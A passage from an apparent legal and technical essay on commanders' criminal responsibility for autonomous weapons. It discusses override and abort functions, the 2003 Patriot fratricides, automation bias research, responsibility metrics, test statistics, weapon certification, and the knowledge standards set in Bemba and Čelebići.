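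Operators may also hesitate to use a stop function that works. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) observes that people avoid emergency stops and tend to let a doubtful process run, because stopping is disruptive and restarting takes time. It recommends a control that pauses the system briefly and then lets it resume. On a munition that can circle, this would be a "hold" command, which postpones the deadline while someone takes a second look. It would also be the kind of less disruptive measure that the Bemba appeal allows. An interceptor flying at a missile cannot circle, so its crew can only abort or let it continue.

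### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the U.S. Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort the missile in flight, so in principle people had two opportunities to override the system.

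Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and, after the shootdowns, led the Army's study of how to keep its operators vigilant. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes what commanders did after the loss of the Tornado, which the system had classified as a radar-homing missile. They wanted a second look before each shot, so they in effect improvised an override by leaving Patriot in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby. Nothing could then fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

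It failed because of a misunderstanding. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he had forgotten or did not know that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then switched on its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile and detected the F-18 instead.

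An Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch, and it recommended a reprimand because he had not. Hawley calls this hindsight, the same fault that the ICC's appeals judges later found in the Bemba trial judgment. He has never believed the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft, and he thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. If he is right, the abort function was available, but nobody noticed a reason to use it.

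The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, also looked beyond the crews and found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack. Instead, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in thirty days, in airspace where coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft worked very badly. A battery could be "very much alone", and sometimes its link to battalion headquarters was weak. MIT Technology Review adds that the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft and could, in theory, have told them to hold their fire. The people who could order an override therefore often had no way of getting the data that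 might have prompted one.

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode as early as 1992, so he has some stake in this explanation. But the Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion about the crews' trust in the software, although it cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Hawley also reports that the Army reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A court should take that seriously as a factual claim, because it means that an operator's presence is weak evidence that anyone could intervene.

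Automatic mode also had advantages. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. After the second shootdown, the U.S. Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask permission. A commander with a similar system could cite the danger of such delays to explain why she left it in automatic mode.

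The shootdowns would not have supported a case of command responsibility, since the crews believed they were firing at enemy missiles and no subordinate had committed a war crime. The Army treated the tactical director's conduct as a disciplinary matter. The incidents still offer a court a detailed record of how a weapon's built-in override can be unusable in battle.

### Whether people step in

Hawley thinks people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and intervening at the right moment. The Army general who asked for the study described the difficulty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists call one part of the problem automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. A person may accept bad advice from the system or fail to act because it gave no alert. Failing to act is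 the greater worry for someone supervising a weapon.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets sorted pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After answering, they usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

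The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the public. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when they had read that their adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, while this difference hardly affected the public. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, members of the public followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 9 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to this error and think their education may be the reason, though the experiment cannot prove it.

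The time limits resemble the 8 seconds in the munition example, but the cadets' task was easier. None of them had been watching a screen all night, and all of them had formed their own opinion before they saw the machine's output, whereas the operator of a supervised weapon often sees the weapon's choice first.

Other research suggests that automation bias depends on who is deciding and what is at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine used participants who were paid to do quick online tasks in which they had no stake. Among experts doing something close to their real jobs, the evidence was much weaker or absent. This is mildly encouraging for armed forces, but it also makes it harder for a commander to argue that her operators would inevitably have deferred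 to the machine, since how she trained them may have made a difference.

Even an alert and experienced person can only react to signs that something is wrong. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes an incident in the Afghan mountains in 2009, when Ramos was leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos uses the story to argue that people should keep the decision to kill, but he grants that a machine that flagged contradictions might have helped him. When every source agrees, nothing prompts the first step of an override, and a commander in that position could hardly be blamed for not ordering an abort.

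### Lost links and swarms

To override the weapon, the operator must receive its picture over the radio link and send a command back. If each direction works nine times in ten and they fail independently, both work only 81 per cent of the time. Jamming makes this worse because the enemy chooses when to jam.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes "last mile" systems, which select and attack the final target within narrow limits that people have set beforehand. This autonomy is meant for situations where direct control fails or becomes unreliable. The South Korean anti-tank missile Cheongeom, for example, can lock on to fixed targets without its operator in an emergency. Records of such a weapon's ordinary flights could mislead a court, because they may show an operator in full control of a hundred missions when the case concerns a mission in which the link failed and the software took over.

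Designers have to decide what a weapon does when it loses its communications link. If it breaks off the attack, the enemy can defeat it by jamming, but if it carries on, jamming can prevent a human from overriding it. Where the unit can choose this setting before launch, the choice is a preventive measure that does not depend on the link. A commander who chose "continue" for an attack on an isolated radar station has an obvious justification. She would find it harder to justify the same setting over a town, particularly if she had been told that the operator was not to be trusted.

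With several weapons, a single operator may run out of time even if every link works. Suppose he is allowed to abort without asking permission, and three munitions turn towards civilian vehicles at once, each 20 seconds from impact. He stops the first after 14.5 seconds. He then needs another 8 seconds to understand and decide about each of the others, so he could not stop the second until 22.5 seconds or the third until 30.5. He saves one vehicle out of three, although he would have saved any of them if it had been the only one in danger. Passing a test with one munition would therefore prove little about whether the crew could stop several at once.

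A single command that aborts all the munitions together would solve this, but it would also stop lawful attacks. Swarms are also difficult to override because their operators can steer them only indirectly, and a correction may take effect too slowly or unevenly. If the only dependable override brings down the whole swarm, a court would have to ask whether a reasonable commander would have used it. She probably would have done so to save a bus full of people, unless the swarm was her troops' only protection.

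### Measuring the human share

Engineers have tried to calculate how much a person contributes to what an automated system does. An early attempt is the responsibility quantification model, or ResQu, which Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, demonstrate on an autonomous weapon. The weapon classifies each object it detects as a target or not, and an operator settles whether it attacks. The operator's share in the outcome is

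*Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)*

Here *Z* is the outcome (attack or no attack) and *Y* is the weapon's classification. *H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so *H(Z)* is the initial uncertainty about the outcome and *H(Z | Y)* is the uncertainty that remains once the classification is known. The share is 0 if the operator always follows the weapon, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the outcome has nothing to do with the classification.

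For instance, suppose the weapon labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator follows either label nine times in ten. *H(Z)* is then 1 bit and *H(Z | Y)* is about 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is 47 per cent. If the operator follows the label 99 times in a hundred, the share drops to 8 per cent.

Douer and Meyer calculated what share a perfectly rational operator would have in determining the outcome. The share fell below 20 per cent when the weapon was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when the weapon was more than three times as good. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can mislead, because the human may make the final decision and still hardly affect what happens.

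The conclusion is sound, but the model is a poor guide to material ability. It leaves out time, an acknowledged limitation, so an operator who must approve each attack can receive the same score as one who has a few seconds to stop it, even though the difference may decide whether an override was possible. A low score also does not show that the operator was powerless. An operator who examines every target carefully and finds that the weapon is right scores as low as one who never checks.

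Laboratory tests supported the model in part. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students sort rectangles by height with help from a more or a less accurate classifier. When skilled students used the less accurate classifier, the model predicted a human share of 87 per cent and the measured share was 85. When unskilled students used the more accurate one, the model predicted 12 per cent but the measured share was 46, and a second experiment with 30 students measured 43 per cent in the same condition. These students overrated themselves and would have done better by following the machine, which is the opposite of automation bias. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applied the model to simple automation with one type of failure and presented the result as a proof of concept.

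Courts judge single events, for which an average share of responsibility is of little use. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore added two measures. One compares how much the person's own observations and the system's information contributed to the final estimate. The other rates how reasonable the person's action was, with 1 for the best choice given the information available. In their example, a system raises an alert, but the person's own observations strongly suggest there is no signal. Given both, the chance of a real signal is 8 per cent, and 79 per cent of the information comes from the person. Ignoring the alert scores 1, even though the alert turns out to be correct.

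The second measure avoids hindsight because it judges the choice on what the person knew, and an expert witness might find it useful. But the score depends on numerical values that someone would have to assign to outcomes such as a dead civilian or a missed target. Douer and Meyer also set the human contribution at zero when the system alone chose and carried out the action. That rule cannot settle a case about an omission, in which the charge may be that a person with a working abort button did nothing.

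### When an override on paper counts

Since Čelebići, courts have looked for actual power, so an abort function in the manual is not enough. Someone with authority to use it must have been at the controls, the link must have worked in both directions, and the time condition must have been met. The same approach can also work against a commander. If her weapons return to base whenever they lose contact, and she could have switched off the transmitter, she had a way to stop the attack even though no manual lists it as an override.

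*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes scoring a weapon's design 0 if it has no abort path, 0.5 if the path depends on a channel that may be unavailable in operation, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. A buyer could use these scores to compare weapons. If a weapon scored 0.5, a criminal court would still have to determine whether the channel was available in the minute before the strike.

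Drill records would be some of the best evidence. If a crew usually aborted within 15 seconds in drills under similar jamming, and had 40 seconds on the day, the prosecution can say by when the commander should have ordered an abort and that the order would very probably have worked. Drill times longer than the time available would support the defence just as strongly.

### The commander who never drilled it

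Suppose a unit has a second abort console so that someone other than the operator can stop a weapon. The commander is short of people and has left the console unstaffed for months, and nobody has practised using it. One night an operator launches a weapon at refugees. The commander finds out a minute before impact and orders a clerk to the console, but the clerk cannot work out how to log in.

She can plead that the override failed, and the plea is valid for that minute because the legal test is what she was able to do, and she could not stop the weapon. Her own neglect caused this, but, as with the commander who had the antennas removed, no rule allows a court to treat her as still having the power she had given up.

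The plea is no defence to an allegation that she should have acted earlier. She had been able to staff the console for months. If someone had warned her that afternoon about what the operator was planning, leaving the console unstaffed that night was an ordinary failure to prevent a crime. Without any warning, actual or constructive, it was bad management, for which her superiors could discipline her. Her shortage of people would matter even if she had been warned, but providing one trained person for one night is a small demand.

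Her position would be worse if she had given no order and argued afterwards that an undrilled crew would have failed anyway. A prosecutor could respond by testing how long untrained people need at the same console. If most manage the override in 40 seconds, her lack of drills does not show that the attempt was hopeless. But the prosecution still bears the burden of proof, which gives commanders an awkward incentive to avoid drills, because drills produce records that prosecutors could use against them.

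Civil law deals with such neglect more directly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a responsible director or public official could not authorise an unpredictable AI agent without some means of limiting and revoking its authority, because the law of negligence weighs the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm. By that standard, an abort console that nobody can operate is hard to excuse. But a prosecution under Article 28, unlike a negligence claim, requires a subordinate's crime and a commander who had reason to expect one.

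It also matters who could have arranged the training. Patriot crews rarely stayed in their jobs long enough to become proficient, and Hawley blames the Army's routine personnel practices, which no battery commander could change. Simulators prepare people badly for the extreme situations in which an override is most needed. Hawley reports that even after the Army changed its training, similar incidents occurred in tests whenever events departed from the script. A captain who drilled her crew with the time and equipment she had would have a stronger defense than the general who set the length of the course.

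## Requiring verification and validation

Crew drills do not show whether a weapon's software will mistake a bus for an army truck. Someone has to test the weapon for that, usually long before a field commander receives it. Scharf and Bazzy observe that people may be able to control an artificial intelligence directly only at earlier stages, such as design or testing. Most commanders take no part in design or testing, but they can ask what the testers found and sometimes run a test of their own.

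### Four checks on one weapon

The army's contract for the truck-hunting weapon in the earlier examples might require it to recognise a certain model of army truck in 95 per cent of a set of images, stay inside its search area, and break off within two seconds of an abort command. Verification checks whether the weapon meets these three requirements. It could meet them all and still attack refugees, because the contract has no requirement about civilian trucks.

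Validation checks whether the weapon does what its users need. They need it to destroy army trucks and leave other vehicles alone, even in rain and dust and on roads where some civilians drive old army trucks. The people validating it would therefore put civilian trucks in front of its sensors. If it attacks them, the fault may lie with the specification rather than the manufacturer.

In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the weapon in conditions that resemble combat. The Defense Science Board (2024) contrasts this with developmental testing, which checks whether a system can meet its design requirements. Developmental testing is therefore mostly verification. Operational testing is one of the main ways to validate a weapon, and it might show that tired operators put the search area in the wrong place, or that jamming lengthens an abort from two seconds to nine.

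Lawyers carry out the remaining check. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". For the truck-hunting weapon, the lawyers would use the test results to decide whether a crew can direct it at a specific military objective. They might approve it for open country without civilian traffic but not for towns. Their approval covers the weapon's intended use but doesn't clear any particular attack, so the commander must still take precautions in each one.

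Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, complains that Article 36 gives very little guidance on how to review weapons, and that very few states have a robust review programme. He suspects that states importing weapons assumed the producing state had already reviewed them. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires verification and validation, realistic testing and legal review, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). However, War on the Rocks reports that a memorandum of June 2026 ordered the directive to be rewritten.

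Corn's comparison of two older weapons shows why an approval must specify where a weapon may be used. Neither an anti-personnel landmine nor the Phalanx, a gun that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a warship, can tell a civilian from an enemy. Many states have banned the landmine because anyone may step on it. The Phalanx has caused no comparable alarm because hardly anything except an attacking missile flies fast and low towards a warship. If someone moved the gun to the edge of a civilian airfield, the tests that justified its use at sea would be of little use.

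### What a commander can demand

A field commander can ask for the weapon's test records, a list of the conditions in which it is known to fail, and the version of the software the testers used. She can have the weapon fly, with its warhead removed, over a few borrowed civilian trucks to see what it selects. She can delay the launch until she has answers. She does not need the source code to do any of this. If nobody will give her the records, she can report that to her superiors and keep the weapon away from civilians in the meantime.

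The commander cannot rewrite the specification, reserve a test range for six months, commission a new legal review or make the manufacturer retrain the recognition software. Developers and acquisition officials can do these things, and their own liability is a separate question.

A charge that a commander "failed to ensure adequate testing" would blur this division unless it named the test, the people she should have asked for it, and the date. In one afternoon, she could have asked for the records and perhaps borrowed five trucks, but not organised a test campaign. Larger field trials take resources that few field commanders have. ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* reports that in June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's hub for commercial technology, had several companies test attack drones in Alaska amid attempts to jam their signals. An infantry captain could not have arranged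 those trials, but she could ask for the results before using one of the drones.

### What a clean run of trials can prove

Suppose a weapon fails in a proportion *p* of engagements. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence need a run so long that this chance is no more than 5 per cent:

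*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05*, which gives *n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)*

Here *ln* is the natural logarithm. To exclude a failure rate above 1 per cent, the testers need 299 trials without a failure. A weapon with a higher failure rate would pass all 299 less than one time in twenty.

| Trials in a row without a failure | Failure rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | above 45% |
| 20 | above 14% |
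| 299 | above 1% |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% |

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below 1 per cent, testers need 299 trials without a failure, or 473 trials if one fails. Showing a rate below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 trials without a failure. At ten trials a day, 299 trials take a month and 2,995 take ten months, so almost no unit in the field could prove a very low failure rate.

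Even a weapon that tests well can have accidents. The brigade in an earlier example launched 200 weapons in a month. If each engagement has a 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure that month is about 87 per cent. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, it is 18 per cent. A commander would be wrong to conclude from 299 trials with no failures that the weapon does not fail.

The definition of a trial also matters. To test whether the weapon will attack civilian trucks, only trials in which it met one are relevant. A record of 299 clean flights may include just ten such encounters, and ten encounters without a failure can rule out only failure rates above 26 per cent.

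Small trials are much better at finding serious defects than at proving that a weapon is safe. If a weapon attacks half of all civilian trucks, a trial with five trucks has about a 97 per cent chance of revealing the problem, assuming the encounters are independent. A commander who spends an afternoon testing the weapon with borrowed trucks could therefore find an excellent reason to refuse a launch, but she would hardly ever learn enough to trust it near civilians.

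### New terrain, deception and updates

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent future engagements. Repeating a trial with the same three trucks on the same stretch of road adds little information after the first few passes. Trials held only on a dry range in summer do not rule out a high failure rate in snow. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), often finds this kind of gap. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office's common conditions for approving test plans include better coverage of the environments where troops will use the system, such as the Arctic and the tropics.

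An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing conditions that the testers did not. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks one in a thousand ordinary civilian trucks, but three in ten of those draped in military camouflage netting. The enemy then drapes netting over a tenth of the civilian trucks in the area, hoping the weapon will waste its ammunition. The overall failure rate rises from 0.1 per cent to about 3.1 per cent, although the weapon has not changed. More trials with ordinary trucks would not have revealed this. Testers can try to imagine such tricks and include them, but the overall failure rate they estimate will depend on how often the enemy uses each one, which nobody knows beforehand.

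Software updates undermine the calculation differently, because the unit no longer has the program that was tested. Even a small change to the recognition software can make it misclassify vehicles that it used to get right. DOT&E reports that testers examined the resistance to cyber-attack of the AARGM-ER, an American missile that attacks enemy radars, in April 2024, but that several software changes followed and part of the work may have to be repeated. Changes to hardware can have the same effect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *test and evaluation* page reports that Boeing flew prototypes of the T-7A training aircraft for hundreds of hours, but that the design has changed so much that evaluators cannot use the data to judge the aircraft's operational performance.

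Buchan and Tsagourias think commanders should limit which updates install automatically, so that no update compromises the weapon's ability to comply with the law. They also think a commander may be at fault if she ignores an available upgrade that makes the weapon better at telling civilian from military targets. The two duties can conflict because an upgrade that corrects a known fault also makes the old test results less reliable. A sensible compromise is to install the upgrade, repeat the trials most relevant to civilians, and keep the weapon away from civilians until the results are in. A weapon that keeps learning in the field poses a harder problem because its software may change slightly with every mission.

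### The state of military testing

The Pentagon's research and engineering office, OUSD(R&E), acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many systems that use artificial intelligence, and that the methods are still emerging. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, likewise considers these systems too complex to test adequately in dedicated operational tests alone. It wants to use data from a system's whole life, including its service with troops.

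Simulation can supply some of the missing trials. DOT&E notes that safety, security, cost and logistics restrict live testing, and it lists unmanned systems among the areas where the Pentagon lacks test capabilities. But a simulated truck is useful only if the weapon responds to it as it would to a real one, so testers have to compare the simulation with physical tests. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E rejected a test plan because the plan did not provide enough resources for this comparison.

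Another problem is what the testers measure. CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not correspond directly to how it performs in operations. For example, a recognition program might score higher on a library of images after an update but do worse on a dusty road. The report adds that a failed test of an uncrewed system puts people at less risk than one of a crewed aircraft, so testers could change their safety rules and work more efficiently.

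DOT&E's annual figures suggest how often a commander could rely on the testing behind a weapon. In fiscal 2025 the office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4, about the same proportions as in the previous nine years. The shortcomings included early fielding without operational tests, differences between the systems troops received and those tested, and too little data for rigorous analysis. Of the 11 systems whose operational effectiveness the office could assess, it found 4 effective. The figures include systems such as trucks and payroll software, so they are not a failure rate for autonomous weapons, but they show that troops can receive a system before anyone has tested it adequately.

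The AARGM-ER may be such a case. FlightGlobal reports that only one of the missile's three tests against simulated air defences in fiscal 2025 succeeded, and that DOT&E expected the main operational test to happen after the Navy had declared the missile operational. A squadron commander could therefore receive the missile after it was formally declared ready but before the test that would best show how it performs in combat.

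Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has criticised this system twice within a year. In December 2025 it found that Pentagon policies did not fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). In June 2026 it warned that the drive to field weapons faster could outpace DOT&E, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). If weapons arrive sooner and with less testing, the records will contain less information, and field commanders will have more reason to ask for them.

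### Testing in place of training

Corn gives the fullest argument for why testing matters. He begins by describing soldiers as autonomous weapon systems, since they too make their own decisions in battle. Armies entrust soldiers with lethal force because they train them, place them under commanders who continue the training, and punish misconduct. Every day, a commander influences how her soldiers use their judgment, partly through what she tolerates.

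A commander cannot influence a weapon's software the way she influences her soldiers. Corn compares the weapon to a replacement who arrives straight from basic training and goes into battle before he can train with his unit. Even this soldier would start to absorb the unit's attitude to the law, but the weapon will not, and the commander must take its abilities "on faith". Testing therefore has to take the place of training. Corn concludes that armed forces must not field a weapon if nobody can validate its ability to comply with the law.

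He does not demand perfection, since armies deploy soldiers knowing that a few will commit crimes. But he wants more confidence in a weapon than in a new soldier, because the commander cannot correct the weapon later and because experts can examine software more thoroughly than anyone can examine a human mind. As an example of a hidden defect, he mentions Robert Bales, the American sergeant whose defect went undetected until he murdered Afghan villagers in 2012.

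Corn's second reason is less convincing now. He expected experts to "debug" a weapon's artificial intelligence to a high degree of certainty, but the Pentagon's testers now say that many such systems are hard to test comprehensively. This does not refute his conclusion. If validation is harder than he thought, his rule would keep more weapons out of service, or at least confine them to places where their mistakes cannot hurt civilians.

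Corn also underestimates the field commander's influence. He thinks she will have very little say in how the weapon fights once she has followed its rules for use, but those rules may leave her to choose the road, the hour and the size of the search area. His own proposal that armed forces define each weapon's "task and purpose" before developing it would help. Developers could then test the weapon for that task, much as an army trains a unit for a particular kind of mission and avoids sending it on a very different one. A field commander can then limit the weapon to the task for which it passed its tests.

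### Certification before combat

Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, draws a more radical conclusion from the same shift towards early decisions. He rejects "meaningful human control" if it means that a person must supervise the weapon in battle and be able to stop it. He instead proposes "meaningful human certification", a term he takes from the engineer M. L. Cummings. Before combat, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers.

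His main reason is that people decide better when they have time. He cites an experiment in which trained officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in a realistic simulation of a ship's air-defence post. They neglected the reliability of their sources and remembered more of the information that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers did no better than trainees. Programmers and the people who activate a weapon can usually work more slowly, discuss alternatives and review how it performed on earlier missions.

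This argument is persuasive about the last few seconds before a strike, when an override often comes too late anyway, but less so about how institutions certify weapons in practice. Officials who approve weapons are rarely under fire, but they face deadlines, budgets and superiors who want the weapon in service, and the GAO's warnings are about this pressure. A certifier can also be biased towards a weapon that colleagues have spent ten years on. Heller accepts that certifiers may trust a machine too much or too little, and claims only that they are less likely to do so than someone supervising it in battle.

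His standard, "at least as well as human soldiers", is useful because it measures a weapon against soldiers rather than perfection. But a weapon might make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall and still fail badly in a situation any soldier would recognise, such as encountering a school bus with a red cross painted on its roof. A certificate that gave only the average would omit these failures, which are what a commander most needs to know about.

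Certification also fails if the commander does not learn what the certifier knows. In one of Heller's examples, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The programmer who tested its object recognition knew it could make this mistake, but the officer who activated it did not. Heller concludes that the programmer could be liable for aiding and abetting a war crime while the officer could not, though it is unclear whose crime the programmer would have aided if the officer was innocent. A line about police uniforms in the test summary would have allowed the officer to keep the weapon away from police stations.

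Heller agrees with Spadaro that a machine cannot be a subordinate, so he does not use certification to make commanders liable for the weapon's own mistakes.

### How far a commander may rely on a certificate

Buchan and Tsagourias set a moderate standard. A commander must ensure that the weapon has been tested and verified to work as expected, and that it is reliable and secure against tampering. She need not test every aspect, which they call nearly impossible because the weapon may contain so many lines of code. But she must take all necessary and reasonable measures to identify and resolve defects before deployment, and she must understand the weapon well enough to be confident that it will comply with the law and that she can intervene if necessary.

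They add that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon in an environment where she has not tested it. Taken literally, this would keep all weapons out of any new theatre of war. A more workable rule would require the new environment to resemble the tested one only in the ways that affect the likely failures. A desert test may be good evidence of how accurate a weapon's clock will be in a forest, but poor evidence of whether the weapon can recognise a truck half hidden by trees.

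For most commanders, taking reasonable measures will largely mean relying on other people's work. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, describes a commander who must answer for targets that an artificial intelligence recommended. She neither built nor reviewed the system, cannot fully audit it, and may have ninety seconds to decide. The article adds that Australia's defence policy on artificial intelligence, issued in March 2026, sets out principles but no operational standard yet. The example concerns decision support, but a commander who receives a finished autonomous weapon depends on its testers at least as much.

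The Bemba majority asked whether the flaws in other people's inquiries were serious, whether the commander knew of them, and whether he could have corrected them. A court could ask the same questions about a gap in a weapon's certificate. A field commander can seldom have the weapon retested to fill the gap, but she can often avoid the problem by using the weapon only in conditions that the tests covered.

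On this approach, a commander can usually rely on a certificate if it covers her software version, her intended target and conditions similar to the current ones, and she has no reason to doubt it. She should investigate further if the software has changed since the tests, a known failure condition is present, or her crews have reported odd behaviour. How much she must investigate depends on the stakes and her alternatives. If a weapon's ability to recognise trucks in fog is untested, that hardly matters over empty desert, but it is a good reason not to use the weapon over a road full of refugees, particularly if she can wait for the fog to lift. In an emergency, she may reasonably accept larger gaps in testing than in a planned strike.

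A gap in testing does not by itself establish command responsibility, because the prosecution must still prove an underlying crime. But testing can matter directly when a commander relies on a technical safeguard to stop a subordinate.

Suppose someone has warned a commander that one of her operators may aim at refugees. She leaves him at his post because the weapon has a lock that rejects any search area containing a protected road, and the certificate records 299 successful trials of that lock. Overnight, an update changes the format of the maps, so the lock can no longer read the list of protected roads. In the morning, the operator draws a search area over one of those roads and launches the weapon.

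She could have moved him to other work, which would have required no engineering. But the Bemba appeal allows a less disruptive measure if the commander reasonably expects it to work, and on the previous day the certificate made that expectation reasonable. If she did not know about the update and had no reason to ask, she has a respectable defence, though a prosecutor would reply that she should have responded to such a serious warning with more than a software lock. If she knew about the update, her reliance on the old trials is much harder to defend. Before the crew came on duty, a technician could have entered a search area over a protected road to see whether the weapon rejected it. The lock now failed every time, so one attempt would have revealed the fault.

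## Knowledge of the danger and causation

In the last example, a technician could have exposed the broken lock with a single attempt, so the commander had the means to discover the fault. To be liable under Article 28, she must also have known, or been at fault for not knowing, that a subordinate was committing a crime or about to commit one. The crime must have occurred "as a result of" her failure to control her forces properly.

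### Notice and the duty to inquire

The statutes of the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda made a superior liable if he "knew or had reason to know" of his subordinates' crimes. In Čelebići, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges held that a superior had reason to know only if information available to him would have put him on notice. The information could be general, and he need not have read it. But if he had no such information, he was not liable for failing to look for it. Vuletić's *Rethinking Command Responsibility in the Context of Emerging AI Weapons* reports that the Rwanda tribunal's appeals judges warned that talk of negligence in this context was likely to cause confusion, and that the Yugoslavia tribunal endorsed the warning in the Blaškić appeal.

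The Rome Statute uses the words "should have known" for military commanders. The ICC's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), which sent Bemba to trial, treats this as a form of negligence, a lower standard of fault than the usual intent and knowledge. Under the decision, a commander must take active steps to find out what his troops are doing, whether or not he already has information about a crime.

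The two standards differ most when a commander has heard nothing. If nobody in a unit checks what its autonomous weapons have hit, its commander may escape liability under the tribunals' standard because no information reached her. Under the pre-trial judges' reading, she should have arranged for someone to check.

That reading has little support in the case law. The judges relied on a passage from the Blaškić trial judgment that the ICTY had rejected on appeal in 2004, and International Justice Monitor criticises them for not mentioning this. The rejection weakens the precedent more than the conclusion, because the ICTY was interpreting its own statute, which is worded differently. The trial judges later convicted Bemba on the basis of what he actually knew, so they did not have to decide what he should have known.

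Two of the judges who acquitted him, Christine Van den Wyngaert and Howard Morrison, discussed the difference in a separate opinion to the appeal judgment (ICC, 2018). They compared a commander who should have known to a doctor who sees symptoms but has not yet made a diagnosis. Such a commander is at fault for not monitoring his subordinates adequately, whereas one who knows of a crime is judged on what he did about it. They added that a commander may follow up every symptom properly and still not discover the crime. The two dissenting judges thought Article 28 contained a single mental element covering both cases.

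### Two strikes and a technical report

An operator launches an autonomous weapon over a road that, according to good intelligence, carries only army traffic. The weapon destroys a farm truck and kills the family inside, and nobody can explain why.

The operator has probably committed no crime under the Rome Statute, since he expected to hit army trucks and was not virtually certain that civilians would die. If the programmers and the commander also had no reason to expect anything else, no one may be criminally liable for the deaths. State responsibility is a separate question, which SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes as unresolved. The United States maintains that unintended harm from a malfunction does not in itself violate humanitarian law. Switzerland argues that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and harm caused by their autonomous weapons, even after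 a malfunction.

The commander does not yet know that it was a malfunction. A deliberate attack would have left the same burnt truck, so under either standard she has reason to inquire. She should ask the operator how he chose the search area, secure the weapon's logs and send them to technicians, and keep the weapon away from civilians in the meantime. If the first news of the deaths comes from a hostile broadcaster, she may doubt it, but she can still send a drone to look at the road. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison accept that such doubt can rule out actual knowledge, and they thought the trial judges had been too quick to dismiss evidence that Bemba's officers distrusted reports by Radio France Internationale.

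On Wednesday the technicians report that the software mistakes every truck with a wet canvas cover for an army truck. The commander now has a specific danger to deal with, and she must warn her crews and keep the weapons away from civilian roads in the rain until someone fixes the fault.

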